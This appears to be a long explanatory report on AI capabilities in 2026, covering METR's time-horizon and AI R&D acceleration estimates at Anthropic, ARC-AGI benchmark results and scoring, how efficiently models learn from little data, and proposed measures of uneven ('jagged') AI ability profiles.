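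### Comparing these results with METR's

Ramez Naam compared benchmark horizons with company data for tasks that AI completes 80% of the time, and found a 33-fold gap for OpenAI and a 41-fold gap for Google. He also calculated that the best models on September 1 should have had an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours, which was 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's. Those ratios imply internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

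OpenAI's published success rates allow a rough check. METR's formula needs two points to fix a curve, and the table above supplies two for each month. If the typical task in each band is in the middle on a logarithmic scale, at about 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the formula gives these horizons:

| | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | About 50 minutes | About 13 minutes |
| October 2026 | About 2 hours 15 minutes | About 16 minutes |

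The October figure of 16 minutes is close to Naam's 12. The table also fits his observation that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew slowly. But the 50% horizon grew by a factor of 2.6 in seven months, doubling about every five months. That is only somewhat slower than the 3.6-month doubling time in METR's latest update, so the slow growth Naam emphasizes depends heavily on using the 80% horizon. The 80% figures are also uncertain, because each curve has only two points and is extended to tasks much shorter than any in OpenAI's two bands.

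The benchmark side of Naam's comparison is uncertain too. He inferred the horizons he used from models' scores on Epoch AI's index; METR did not measure them. METR's own estimate for GPT-6 Astra is about a work week at 50% success, and a curve like the one in the earlier worked example would make its 80% horizon about 4 hours, far below 26.7 hours. Four hours is still about 20 times OpenAI's 12 minutes, and the gap at 50% success is similar, about 18-fold. METR (2026) warns that the error in its horizons has typically been a factor of two in each direction, and more for recent models.

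A real gap therefore remains, but several differences between the measures could explain part of it:

- METR's human times are for people new to a project. OpenAI's tasks come from researchers who know its code, so the same task may have a shorter estimated time. If newcomers need three times as long, an 18-fold gap shrinks to sixfold.
- At OpenAI, an AI system judges whether the agents succeeded, and in the September report it also left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain.
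- Researchers choose what to give the agents. They may try harder tasks as the agents improve, which would hide some of the improvement.
- Some requests may be impossible, an objection that Naam himself addresses. If one request in ten were impossible for anyone, the agents' success rates on the rest would be higher, and the October 80% horizon would rise from about 16 minutes to 26.

Even together, these differences would probably not close the gap completely, because companies can train models on the kind of tasks that METR could score automatically. Naam's conclusion that benchmark horizons overstate what AI can do in ordinary research is therefore well supported, though the exact multiples of 33 and 41 are not. The multiples are also of little use for predicting how quickly the gap will grow.

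### Twice the old pace at Anthropic

On November 5, 2026, METR published evidence that AI was having a significant effect on the pace of progress, even though it could do little research on its own. METR staff had studied Anthropic from the inside from August 12 to October 29, using the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use its models for free. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarizes the findings.

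METR concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR based this estimate mainly on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

Other reasonable ways of analyzing the data gave factors from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR suggested that the difference might arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. METR said it would not be surprised if the true factor were closer to 1.3 or 3.

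Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR was confident that an ordinary cause, such as more computing power, did not explain the faster progress. METR tentatively guessed that AI's help accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, although other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. If the pace of progress doubled and AI supplied 80% of the increase, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.8 times the old rate.

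The main weakness of the assessment is that outsiders can't check most of it. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did this because the information could help other AI developers. METR added that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the matter.

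*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that newer internal models raise the estimated speed-up factor from about 1.7 to 1.9. They also weaken the interpretation that there was a single jump, at Claude Mythos, and otherwise no change of pace, which the public models alone could suggest. Ryan Greenblatt, who follows AI progress closely, had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

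Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatic acceleration", which the company reaches when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. Anthropic told investors that it might reach the threshold imminently. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks it already has. METR, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed with Anthropic that its July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted material.

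Cotra also notes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Suppose the last 12 months brought what would have been two years of progress at the old rate, and each further two years' worth takes half as long as the one before. The waits are then 6, 3, 1.5 months and so on, and their sum approaches 12 months but never reaches it. Scott Alexander's series of ever quicker breakthroughs has the same form, and both results depend on the waits continuing to shrink. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, which is weaker than finding that each wait will be half the last.

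### How uneven AI can speed up research

AI can speed up research a good deal without being able to do all of it. Suppose AI takes over a share f of the work and does it s times as fast, while people do the rest at their old pace. If the parts have to follow one another, the whole gets faster by a factor of

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

| Share of the work that AI speeds up | AI does it 10 times as fast | AI does it instantly |
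|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 5 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 20 |

If an AI does half the work ten times as fast and is useless at the other half, the whole still gets done 1.8 times as fast, which is about what METR's guess implies for Anthropic. Nobody has shown that Anthropic's work divides this way, but the example shows that METR's finding is compatible with the models' failures at judgment tasks.

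Researchers also change how they work when coding gets faster. Kwa, in an analysis that some of his colleagues at METR disagree with, considers the case where work other than coding is a strict bottleneck. If researchers used to spend half their time on that other work, faster coding can at most double the amount of useful code, because even spending all their time on the other work would only double how much of it they do. A company whose code output rises much further must either have found a way around the bottleneck or be writing code that adds little. The number of lines that agents write is therefore a poor measure of how much they speed up research.

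AI research may also suit uneven systems better than most professions do, because many of its tasks have numerical results. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a small pilot in which researchers had eight hours of active working time to make a model-training program run faster. Those using Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that others reached in eight hours with Claude Opus 4.6, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The pilot did not include people working without AI, so the total benefit of AI could be larger. But running time is easy to measure, and the researchers did not have to choose what to work on.

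In the classical picture, AI advances quickly because it improves itself. Yudkowsky imagined a mind that understands its own design well enough to write a better one. At Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026, people still chose the direction of research, while large numbers of agents wrote code, monitored training runs and fixed faults. This resembles UberTool, Robin Hanson's imaginary company that uses its tools to improve its tools, more than a single mind redesigning itself. It is still a form of the feedback that Yudkowsky considered decisive, because better models help produce the next ones sooner.

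It is less certain which abilities the feedback improves. METR's estimate of a doubled pace applies to well-specified tasks, so it doesn't show that judgment is improving twice as fast. If judgment lags, the work left to people will increasingly limit the overall speed as AI handles the rest. Epoch AI's results suggest that judgment is improving, since Claude's average rose from 65% to 82% between two reports published about three weeks apart, though changes in the tasks or the grading may account for some of that gain.

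The formula also shows how much of the work AI would have to take over for progress to be as fast as Yudkowsky imagined. AI took about five years to cross the human range in mathematics. To make that much progress in four weeks, research would have to run 65 times as fast. Even if AI did its part instantly, people could then do only about 1.5% of the work they do now.

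## Learning unfamiliar tasks from little experience

A new employee at Epoch AI would also make mistakes at first, but would soon learn what its charts should look like and which experiments colleagues would send back. If AI models could learn this way, the gaps in their abilities would matter much less, because a model could fill them on the job. A learner's *sample efficiency* is how little data or experience it needs to reach a given level. Yudkowsky expected a well-designed mind to need less data than a person does.

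A language model can learn a new task from a few examples, but only after training on enormous amounts of text. Its parameters are normally fixed after training, so it has to work out new tasks from the text in its prompt. GPT-3, for example, needed only three examples to translate a French word, but it had already been trained on hundreds of billions of words.

### Words heard and words read

A child hears up to about ten million words a year, or up to about 100 million by age ten. Developers count training text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words and average about three-quarters of an English word. GPT-3 trained on 300 billion tokens, Meta's Llama 3 on about 15 trillion and Alibaba's Qwen3 on about 36 trillion. The companies behind the leading models of 2026 don't publish their figures.

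| Learner | Words heard or read | Compared with the child |
|---|---|---|
| Ten-year-old child | Up to 100 million | 1 |
| GPT-3 (2020) | About 225 billion | About 2,000 times |
| Llama 3 (2024) | About 11 trillion | About 110,000 times |
| Qwen3 (2025) | About 27 trillion | About 270,000 times |

At ten million words a year, a person would need 2.7 million years to hear as much language as Qwen3 read.

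Counting words leaves out everything else a child sees, hears and touches, but this extra data can't explain most of the gap in language learning between children and language models. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and by a common estimate the eyes send the brain about ten million bits a second. That comes to around 70 trillion bytes, about as much data as the text Llama 3 trained on. But much of this visual data is repetitive, and children born blind still learn to speak without hearing anything like 100,000 times as many words as sighted children.

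Evolution also gave the child a head start. The human genome holds less than a gigabyte of data, tens of thousands of times less than Llama 3's training text, so it can't contain a comparable amount of knowledge. But it could contain a very good learning procedure, which developers would most like to copy.

The child also learns far less in total. Ten-year-olds know one or two languages and a good deal about everyday life, whereas Llama 3 learned some law, medicine and programming in dozens of languages. A fairer comparison would measure how much text each needs to reach the same level on the same task. BabyLM, a yearly research contest, lets entrants train models on at most 100 million words. Its best small models have come close to much larger ones at distinguishing grammatical from ungrammatical sentences, but they contain very little knowledge about the world. Learning grammar therefore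 takes much less text than the table suggests, and much of the remaining text goes toward breadth of knowledge.

### Puzzles with a few examples

François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, proposed in 2019 to define intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills. A high level of skill does not by itself show intelligence under this definition, because a developer can produce skill by supplying more training data. AlphaZero passed the best chess players within hours, but it played millions of games to do so, far more than anyone could play in a lifetime. A person who became a decent player after fifty games would be the more intelligent learner by Chollet's definition.

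To measure this kind of intelligence, Chollet made a set of visual puzzles now known as ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of colored grids. The solver has to find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Language models receive the colors as numbers. Here is an invented puzzle in the same format, in which 0 is black, 3 is green and 4 is yellow:

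```
Example 1
0 0 0 0 0        0 0 0 0 0
0 3 3 3 0        0 3 3 3 0
0 3 0 3 0   ->   0 3 4 3 0
0 3 3 3 0        0 3 3 3 0
0 0 0 0 0        0 0 0 0 0

Example 2
3 3 3 0 0 0 0        3 3 3 0 0 0 0
3 0 3 0 3 3 3   ->   3 4 3 0 3 3 3
3 3 3 0 3 0 0        3 3 3 0 3 0 0
0 0 0 0 3 3 3        0 0 0 0 3 3 3

Test
0 3 3 3 3 0
0 3 0 0 3 0
0 3 3 0 3 3   ->   ?
0 0 3 0 0 3
0 0 3 3 3 3
```

From the first example alone, the rule could be to put yellow in the middle of any green shape. The second example rules this out, because the shape on the right has a gap in its side and is unchanged. The remaining simple rule is to fill any area that green completely encloses. In the test grid, green encloses a crooked passage of five black cells, which should all turn yellow. The puzzle requires no knowledge beyond a sense of inside and outside, which young children have.

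*ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that two people who tried the private ARC-AGI-1 puzzles scored 97% and 98%. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) reports that the program that won the first contest, in 2020, solved about 20% by searching through combinations of hand-written rules, and that scores stayed below 20% until 2024. Making language models larger did not help much. Models began to do well only once they could reason at length before answering, or once developers let them train briefly on each puzzle's examples during the test.

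ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025, with puzzles whose rules combine several steps. An average puzzle takes a person about five minutes, compared with thirty seconds in the first version. At least two members of the public solved each puzzle. OpenAI's o3 scored 3% when Chollet and his colleagues described the test that May. Eighteen months later, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8%, according to ARC Prize, the foundation that now runs the tests.

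Part of this gain probably came from practice. The foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that Google's Gemini 3, in one attempt, called the number 3 green and the number 6 magenta. Those are the right colors, but the prompt had not mentioned colors or named the test, so the model must have seen many such puzzles in training. A developer can also have a model invent new puzzles, solve them, check the answers and train on the solutions, millions of times over. A model trained that way would do well on private puzzles because it had seen something close to most of them, so the test would no longer measure how well it learns from little experience.

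### Games without instructions

The foundation responded by releasing ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026. It consists of small games on a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colors. A player has up to five keys and an undo button and can select a cell, but gets no instructions and isn't told the goal. The designers left out words, numbers and familiar symbols. They also made the private games different from the public ones so that practicing on the public games would help less.

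In a game called s5i5, the screen shows colored mechanisms that can turn or change length. Most cells do nothing when selected, but a few change a mechanism. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* quotes the model's notes from play, which record that one cell shortened the mechanism of color 9, another lengthened that of color 14 and a third rotated something. After finding the controls, the model could write a plan in its own shorthand, such as extending color 8 to length 3, retracting color 10 to length 2 and then shortening color 8 to length 1. Later levels reuse what players learned in earlier ones and add complications.

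Random moves rarely complete a level. The designers aimed for a success rate of no more than one in 10,000 tries, but they made the first level of each game easier because it serves as a tutorial. In one game, random play wins the first level once in 355 tries.

To set a standard for each level, the foundation took roughly the median number of actions among the people who completed it. If that number is h and an AI completes the level in a actions, its score for the level is

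score = (h/a)²

Using twice as many actions as the human standard therefore earns 25%. An AI that needs fewer actions than people can earn a small bonus, which the foundation caps. Later levels count for more, so in a game with five levels the weights are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. Suppose the human standard is 10 actions on every level, and an AI takes 10 on the first, 20 on the second and 40 on the third, then gets stuck. Its score for the game is

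(1 × 100% + 2 × 25% + 3 × 6.25%) / 15 = 11.25%

It has completed three levels out of five but gets only 11%, because it learned slowly and missed the levels that count most.

Only moves in the game count as actions. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) notes that an AI can think for any length of time between moves without losing points. The score therefore measures how much experience of the game an AI needs, not how much computing it does with that experience.

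### From under 1% to 100%

When the test came out, the best language model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. Completing just the first level of a five-level game at human speed earns 6.7% of that game's points, so a score of 0.50% is equivalent to doing that in one game out of thirteen. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* reports that a small neural network that learned by reinforcement as it played had scored 12.58% in an earlier preview of the test, though the preview had different games.

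By September, GPT-6 Astra was scoring far higher, but its score depended heavily on the *test setup*, the software around a model during an evaluation, such as its tools, memory and instructions. The foundation now reports results for a standard setup, which is the same for all models, and for a setup adapted to each provider's own software.

| Model | Date | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3, standard | ARC-AGI-3, adapted |
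|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | May 2025 | 3% | | |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March 2026 | | 0.5% | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 92.5% | 7.8% | |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 95.0% | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October 2026 | 91.3% | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 93.8% | 79% or 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 95.8% | 70.3% | 100% |

*Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the lower figure for Fable 5.2, and *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), published three weeks later, gives the higher one. With either figure, Claude leads on the standard setup and GPT-6.2 Astra leads on the adapted one.

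The foundation had studied 160 attempts by two earlier models and attributed their failures to three systematic reasoning errors, The Decoder reports in *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) identified another major cause in the test setup. The standard software discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so GPT-5.6 Sol had to work out the game again each time from a record of its moves and some brief notes.

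The software also dropped the oldest part of that record once it exceeded 175,000 characters. Each screen has 4,096 cells, so the record could hold at most about 42 screens. People need about 50 moves for the sixth level of one of the games, which means a model could lose the beginning of a level before reaching its end.

OpenAI changed both things by keeping the model's reasoning from one move to the next and having the model summarize the record when it grew too long. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced only a sixth as much text. OpenAI uses both features in its ordinary products, and neither contains any advice about the games, so the adapted setup is very different from software written for particular games. One such program raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a game like those its makers had studied, but left it at 0%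 on another game.

GPT-6 Astra's results suggest that keeping the record of the game may matter even more than keeping the reasoning. When users set the model's private reasoning to "none", an option OpenAI provides, Astra had little or no private reasoning to keep, but the adapted setup still raised its score from 35.2% to 96.7%. On the standard setup, it scored lower with a little private reasoning (17.5%) than with none (35.2%). Perhaps without private reasoning it wrote more of its thinking into its replies, which the standard setup kept.

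The adapted setup is fairer for comparing models with people, because the human testers did not have their memories wiped between moves. The foundation defends the standard setup by arguing that a truly general AI should be able to decide for itself what to write down. That is reasonable to test, since knowing what to note is part of learning.

### How far above people

On the adapted setup, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the human standard on 96% of levels, and averaged about half as many. The foundation found that leading models either fail to understand a game or, once they understand it, play about as efficiently as a person. It had expected machines to need much more exploration than people even when they could solve the games.

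However, a score of 100% doesn't put GPT-6.2 Astra above the best human. The test's standard is a typical successful player, so it can't show when AI passes the top of the human range. Ten people tried each game, and the foundation kept it if at least two of them completed every level, so the claim that humans can solve 100% of the games doesn't mean that a typical person can. OpenAI estimates that the average tester scored 48% on the public games, which are easier than the private ones.

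AI therefore went from worse than almost everyone to better than a typical successful player in a little over five months. It took longer to cross the human range in chess, Go and image recognition, although those crossings ended at the level of champions or trained experts. The March scores also made the change look more sudden than it was, because the standard setup limited the models' performance.

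AI passed through the middle of the human range on ARC-AGI-3 very quickly, which is some evidence for the narrow-range claim. The people who took the test had not practiced it the way champions practice chess or mathematics. The models may have had practice, though. OpenAI doesn't publish what it trained Astra on, and training on thousands of similar games would have helped.

People still learn the games at far lower cost. Astra's best run cost $18,817 for 55 private games, or about $340 a game. The foundation paid its testers about $13 for each game they tried, plus $5 for each one they completed, and most of that was for their time. It estimated that electricity equal to the energy their brains used would cost less than a tenth of a cent per game.

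The ability is also confined to the best models. Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scored 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 in November but 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 78.1% and 5.81% in October. Some of the difference may come from the setup, but in July GPT-5.6 Sol was also far better at puzzles with worked examples than at games it had to explore, even with its reasoning kept.

### What the games leave out

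In March, the *ARC-AGI-3* paper argued that models could reason well only in fields where they had plenty of knowledge and training had given them exact feedback. People, by contrast, can reason about things they know nothing about. Astra's success on private games with no instructions is a serious problem for the strong form of this argument. Leading models can now discover the fixed rules of a small, closed world in about as few moves as a person needs, and often fewer.

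The foundation points out that its games have predictable mechanics and definite goals, while the real world is more complex and open-ended. Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of language models, called the result impressive in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026) but wrote that nobody knew how robust the ability was. He expected the model to have plenty of trouble with open-ended tasks and to do best where answers can be checked.

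Epoch AI's October test of office work supports his view. GPT-6 Astra, which could find the hidden controls of s5i5, mistook its own empty runs for a discovery. In a game, a wrong theory soon leads to a move that doesn't do what the player expected, but nothing in that experiment contradicted Astra's theory.

The foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require coming up with new ideas, not just applying known ones. This is another ability that its games mostly don't test.

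### Learning that lasts

The games are also short, because the designers wanted people to finish each one in about twenty minutes, and a model carries its notes between levels but not between games. ARC-AGI-3 therefore doesn't show whether playing forty games makes a model better at the forty-first, or whether it would remember a game a month later.

Employees learn over much longer periods. They remember why last year's project failed and which colleague knows the old code, and much of this eventually becomes habit. A language model with fixed parameters has the same habits on its hundredth day in an office as on its first. It has to store what it learns about the office in notes, files or a saved conversation, then find and reread the right ones each time.

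Better software can make such records more useful. Faisal reports that Alexis Fox and co-authors won the 2026 ARC Prize for best paper with a system that keeps everything a model saw and did and lets the model search that history with code. In another setup that allowed programming, Astra built its own tools for a maze game with guards. It started with a program for finding its way, then added programs for combat and moving patrols, and one that compared its predictions with what happened. Saved programs like these would still work the next day, so they are a form of lasting learning.

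But records can only partly replace experience. Someone can write down a rule such as "raise the token limit if many runs are empty", and a model will probably follow it. It is much harder to write down how an experienced researcher senses that a result looks wrong. People develop that sense through many small corrections that change how they see the next case. The closest equivalent in a language model is further training.

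Companies do keep training their models, and GPT-6, GPT-6.1 and GPT-6.2 all appeared on ARC Prize's list of results within eleven weeks. Every copy of a new version has whatever the training added, which is a great advantage over people, who have to teach each newcomer separately. However, what a model learned in one office reaches the next version only if the developer gets the records and trains on them, and much of what it learned would be confidential or useless to anyone else.

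Small systems can learn by changing their parameters during a task. In the 2024 ARC contest, programs that trained on each puzzle's examples during the test reached 53.5% on ARC-AGI-1, far above earlier winners. But this training was for one puzzle at a time. A model learning this way in an office would have to add new skills month after month without damaging old ones. Such damage has occurred in at least one model, which became worse at following instructions after imitation training in mathematics.

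### Whether anyone tried

The gap between 100 million words and 27 trillion may reflect developers' priorities more than the limits of what is possible. From 2019 to 2024, developers improved language models mainly by adding data and computing power. Text from the web was nearly free, and customers wanted the most capable model, regardless of how much text it was trained on. A company also pays for training once and can then run as many copies of the model as it likes. On this view, data efficiency was never a serious engineering target, so nobody knows how hard it would be to achieve.

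Some cheap experiments support the argument. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Mithil Vakde describes training a small model from scratch on about a thousand puzzles, in an hour and a half on a single gaming graphics card. It solved 44% of the public ARC-AGI-1 test puzzles, more than many language models trained on trillions of words. In the 2026 contest, a model with only 76 million parameters, also trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the public ranking for ARC-AGI-2. The winner a year earlier had scored 24% on the private puzzles with a model fifty times as large.

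One counterargument is that these systems are efficient because their makers narrowed the problem. Vakde's model handles only colored grids, and every concept in the test puzzles also occurs in the training puzzles. The model scored 7% on ARC-AGI-2. A model trained from scratch may also still use a lot of data, because a program can generate millions of practice puzzles. The winning entry, which scored 24%, also relied on machine-generated puzzles.

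Companies also have strong reasons to want data efficiency now, because a model that could learn a profession from as few examples as a trainee sees would make most of their spending on industry-specific training tasks unnecessary. They are still buying these tasks, which suggests that no method for learning this efficiently is ready, even if the serious search for one began only recently.

Neither side has run the experiment that would settle the question, which is to train a general model on roughly as much language as a child encounters and test whether it can then learn law or chemistry from a few textbooks. The reply does show that deciding to close the gap isn't enough to close it. Until the gap closes, it matters most in fields with little training data. The web contains millions of worked mathematics problems, but an organization like Epoch AI produces only a limited number of research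 plans a year.

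## Measuring how uneven AI abilities are

GPT-6 Astra's skill at unfamiliar games and its mistakes in office research point to a *jagged profile*, a set of abilities that is far above human level in some tasks and far below it in others. Tests of single skills can't show how jagged a model is overall, or whether newer models are less jagged. Researchers have therefore tried to describe whole profiles. Some philosophers doubt that one number can sensibly summarize a profile, and if they are right, Yudkowsky's line from the mouse to Einstein is also questionable.

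### Consultants at the jagged frontier

The word "jagged" comes from a 2023 experiment in which 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group did realistic work with or without GPT-4, described in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026). The "frontier" is the boundary between tasks where AI helps and tasks where it does harm. It is jagged because two tasks that look equally hard to a person can lie on opposite sides of it.

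About half the consultants developed an idea for a new shoe, in 18 tasks that ranged from brainstorming to writing a press release. Earlier trials had shown that GPT-4 did such tasks well. The other half advised a fictional company on which of its brands had the most potential. The researchers designed this case so that GPT-4 would struggle. It included a spreadsheet that looked complete, but the right answer depended on details in interview notes. Within each half, a third of the consultants had no AI, a third had GPT-4, and a third had GPT-4 and some training in writing instructions for it.

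| | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shoe tasks: quality, from 1 to 10 | 4.38 | 5.68 | 5.86 |
| Shoe tasks: share completed | 82% | 91% | 93% |
| Brand case: correct answers | 84.5% | 70.6% | 60% |
| Brand case: average time | 38 minutes | 31 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Brand case: rated coherence | 5.86 | 6.90 | 7.33 |

Consultants with AI worked faster and better on the shoe task, and those who had done worst in an earlier exercise improved the most. On the brand case, consultants with AI were right 19 percentage points less often on average than those without it, although their answers seemed more coherent. The trained group did worst, but the difference between the two AI groups is small enough to be due to chance.

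The experiment shows that professionals couldn't easily tell which tasks were beyond GPT-4, even in their own field. The researchers set out to find such a task, so the experiment doesn't measure how common they were. It also tested consultants using GPT-4 rather than GPT-4 alone, so some errors came from consultants who trusted the model too much.

### A profile borrowed from psychology

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) took a broader approach in *A Definition of AGI*. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI with the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They took their list of such an adult's abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists built from a century of statistical work on human test scores. The theory has a general factor at the top, a set of broad abilities below it and over 80 narrow ones at the bottom. According to *A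 minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), a standard version has 16 broad abilities. Hendrycks and colleagues dropped six physical or sensory ones, such as touch and smell, and split long-term memory into storing new information and retrieving stored information.

Each of the ten abilities is worth 10 points, and a total of 100 means AGI. The tests are adapted from ones psychologists give to humans, and people grade the answers by hand.

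| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the warranty period in a document | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve a calculus problem | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip around the available flights | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Add a number to a list, then reverse the list | 2 | 4 |
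| Long-term memory storage | Recall an address mentioned earlier in the day | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List many uses for a pencil | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | Find the way through a pictured maze | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | Write down what a speaker says | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Copy a text against the clock | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

The total more than doubled in two years, but both models scored zero for storing new memories. Both also scored zero out of four points for avoiding invented facts, which is part of memory retrieval. Hendrycks and colleagues call the usual workarounds "capability contortions", meaning that a model uses a strength to make up for a weakness. For example, a very long prompt can substitute for lasting memory, and a web search can make up for unreliable recall. The researchers think these workarounds can make a model look more general than it is, and that long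 prompts fail on tasks that require days or weeks of accumulated context.

Each ability is scored out of 10 points. GPT-5 already scored 10 in mathematics in 2025, so the models that proved famous conjectures a year later would get the same score. The profile therefore can't measure how far a model surpasses an educated adult, only how far it falls short.

In September 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally thought so too. Neither gave a definition, as AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out. Scoring GPT-6 Astra on the ten abilities would have been one way to check, but in August the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5.

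Other researchers have profiled somewhat newer models on a different list of abilities. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) estimates eight abilities for several systems, including two of Google's Gemini 3 models. Language, social understanding and memory for facts were among the strongest. Planning actions and object permanence (the understanding that a hidden object still exists, which children acquire as babies) were among the weakest. The systems differed mainly in their overall level of ability, and the better ones had much the same strengths and weaknesses as the others.

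### Putting a number on jaggedness

Suppose one system performs at the 50th percentile of people on each of four tasks, and another performs at the 99th, 95th, 5th and 1st percentiles. Both average 50. The first could do a job that requires ordinary competence at all four tasks, but the second would fail at two of them. An employer who needed exceptional work only on the first task would still want the second system.

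Raw test scores don't show such a profile either. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest part of FrontierMath, 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, and 41.4% on AutomationBench. These scores vary widely, but 41.4% could be a strength or a weakness, depending on whether a skilled person would score 20% or 95%.

Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, propose measuring every task against people. The paper comes from Google DeepMind. If people average μ on a task with a standard deviation of σ, and a model scores x, its position is

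z = (x − μ) / σ

Here z is the number of standard deviations the model scores above or below the human average. To keep a few extreme results from dominating, the method counts anything above 3 as 3 and anything below −3 as −3. The jaggedness index J is the standard deviation of a model's z values across all tasks. A model with the same z value on every task has a J of 0. In the percentile example, the even system has a J of 0, while the other has z values of about 2.33, 1.64, −1.64 and −2.33 and a J of 2.0.

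Morris and colleagues illustrate the method with two of Google's models and two tests, the AIME mathematics contest and the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. The last row shows the result for a hypothetical model with perfect scores on both tests.

| | z in mathematics | z in puzzles | Average z | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.99 | −1.02 | 0.49 | 1.50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.29 | 0.47 | 1.38 | 0.91 |
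| Perfect scores | 2.50 | 1.57 | 2.04 | 0.47 |

By this measure Gemini became much smoother from one version to the next. However, the index was bound to fall as the models approached full marks. Contestants average 6.24 out of 15 on the AIME, with a standard deviation of 3.5, so no model can score above 2.50 there, however good it is at mathematics. The mathematics score also compares Gemini with expert contestants, while the puzzle score compares it with people in general. If both had used people in general, Gemini would have been further ahead in mathematics and its profile would have looked more jagged. Morris and colleagues offer the numbers only as an illustration and leave real measurements to later research.

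Any real measurement would also depend on the list of tasks, since splitting one skill on the list into five would change J without any change in the model. Three kinds of list have been suggested. A list of mental abilities, like that of Hendrycks and colleagues, is short, but nobody has established that a model's scores on such tests predict how well it does real work. A list of practical skills is easier to interpret but may be too long to manage, since a European catalogue has about 14,000. A list of what people actually use AI for would always mean measuring after the fact.

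### The case against a line

Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), two philosophers at the University of California, Riverside, think this kind of arbitrariness is unavoidable. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, they reject the idea that all minds fall on one scale from less to more intelligent. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. There are countless goals and environments, and a mind can do well with some and badly with others. To get a single number, someone has to sort the tasks into types, weight each type and combine the scores. For any system they choose, another that is about equally plausible will give a very different result.

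The ordinary average of GPT-5's ten scores is 57%. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects to weighting the scores equally, because a model could earn nine points for speed while being unable to retain anything new. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) also calculates geometric means, in which strengths make up for weaknesses much less. The geometric mean is the tenth root of the ten scores multiplied together, so GPT-5's zero for memory storage makes the whole result zero. Replacing that zero with 1% gives 39%, and replacing it with a ten-thousandth of a percent gives 15%. GPT-5's overall score therefore depends on the averaging method and the replacement value, and the test results can't show which of these to use.

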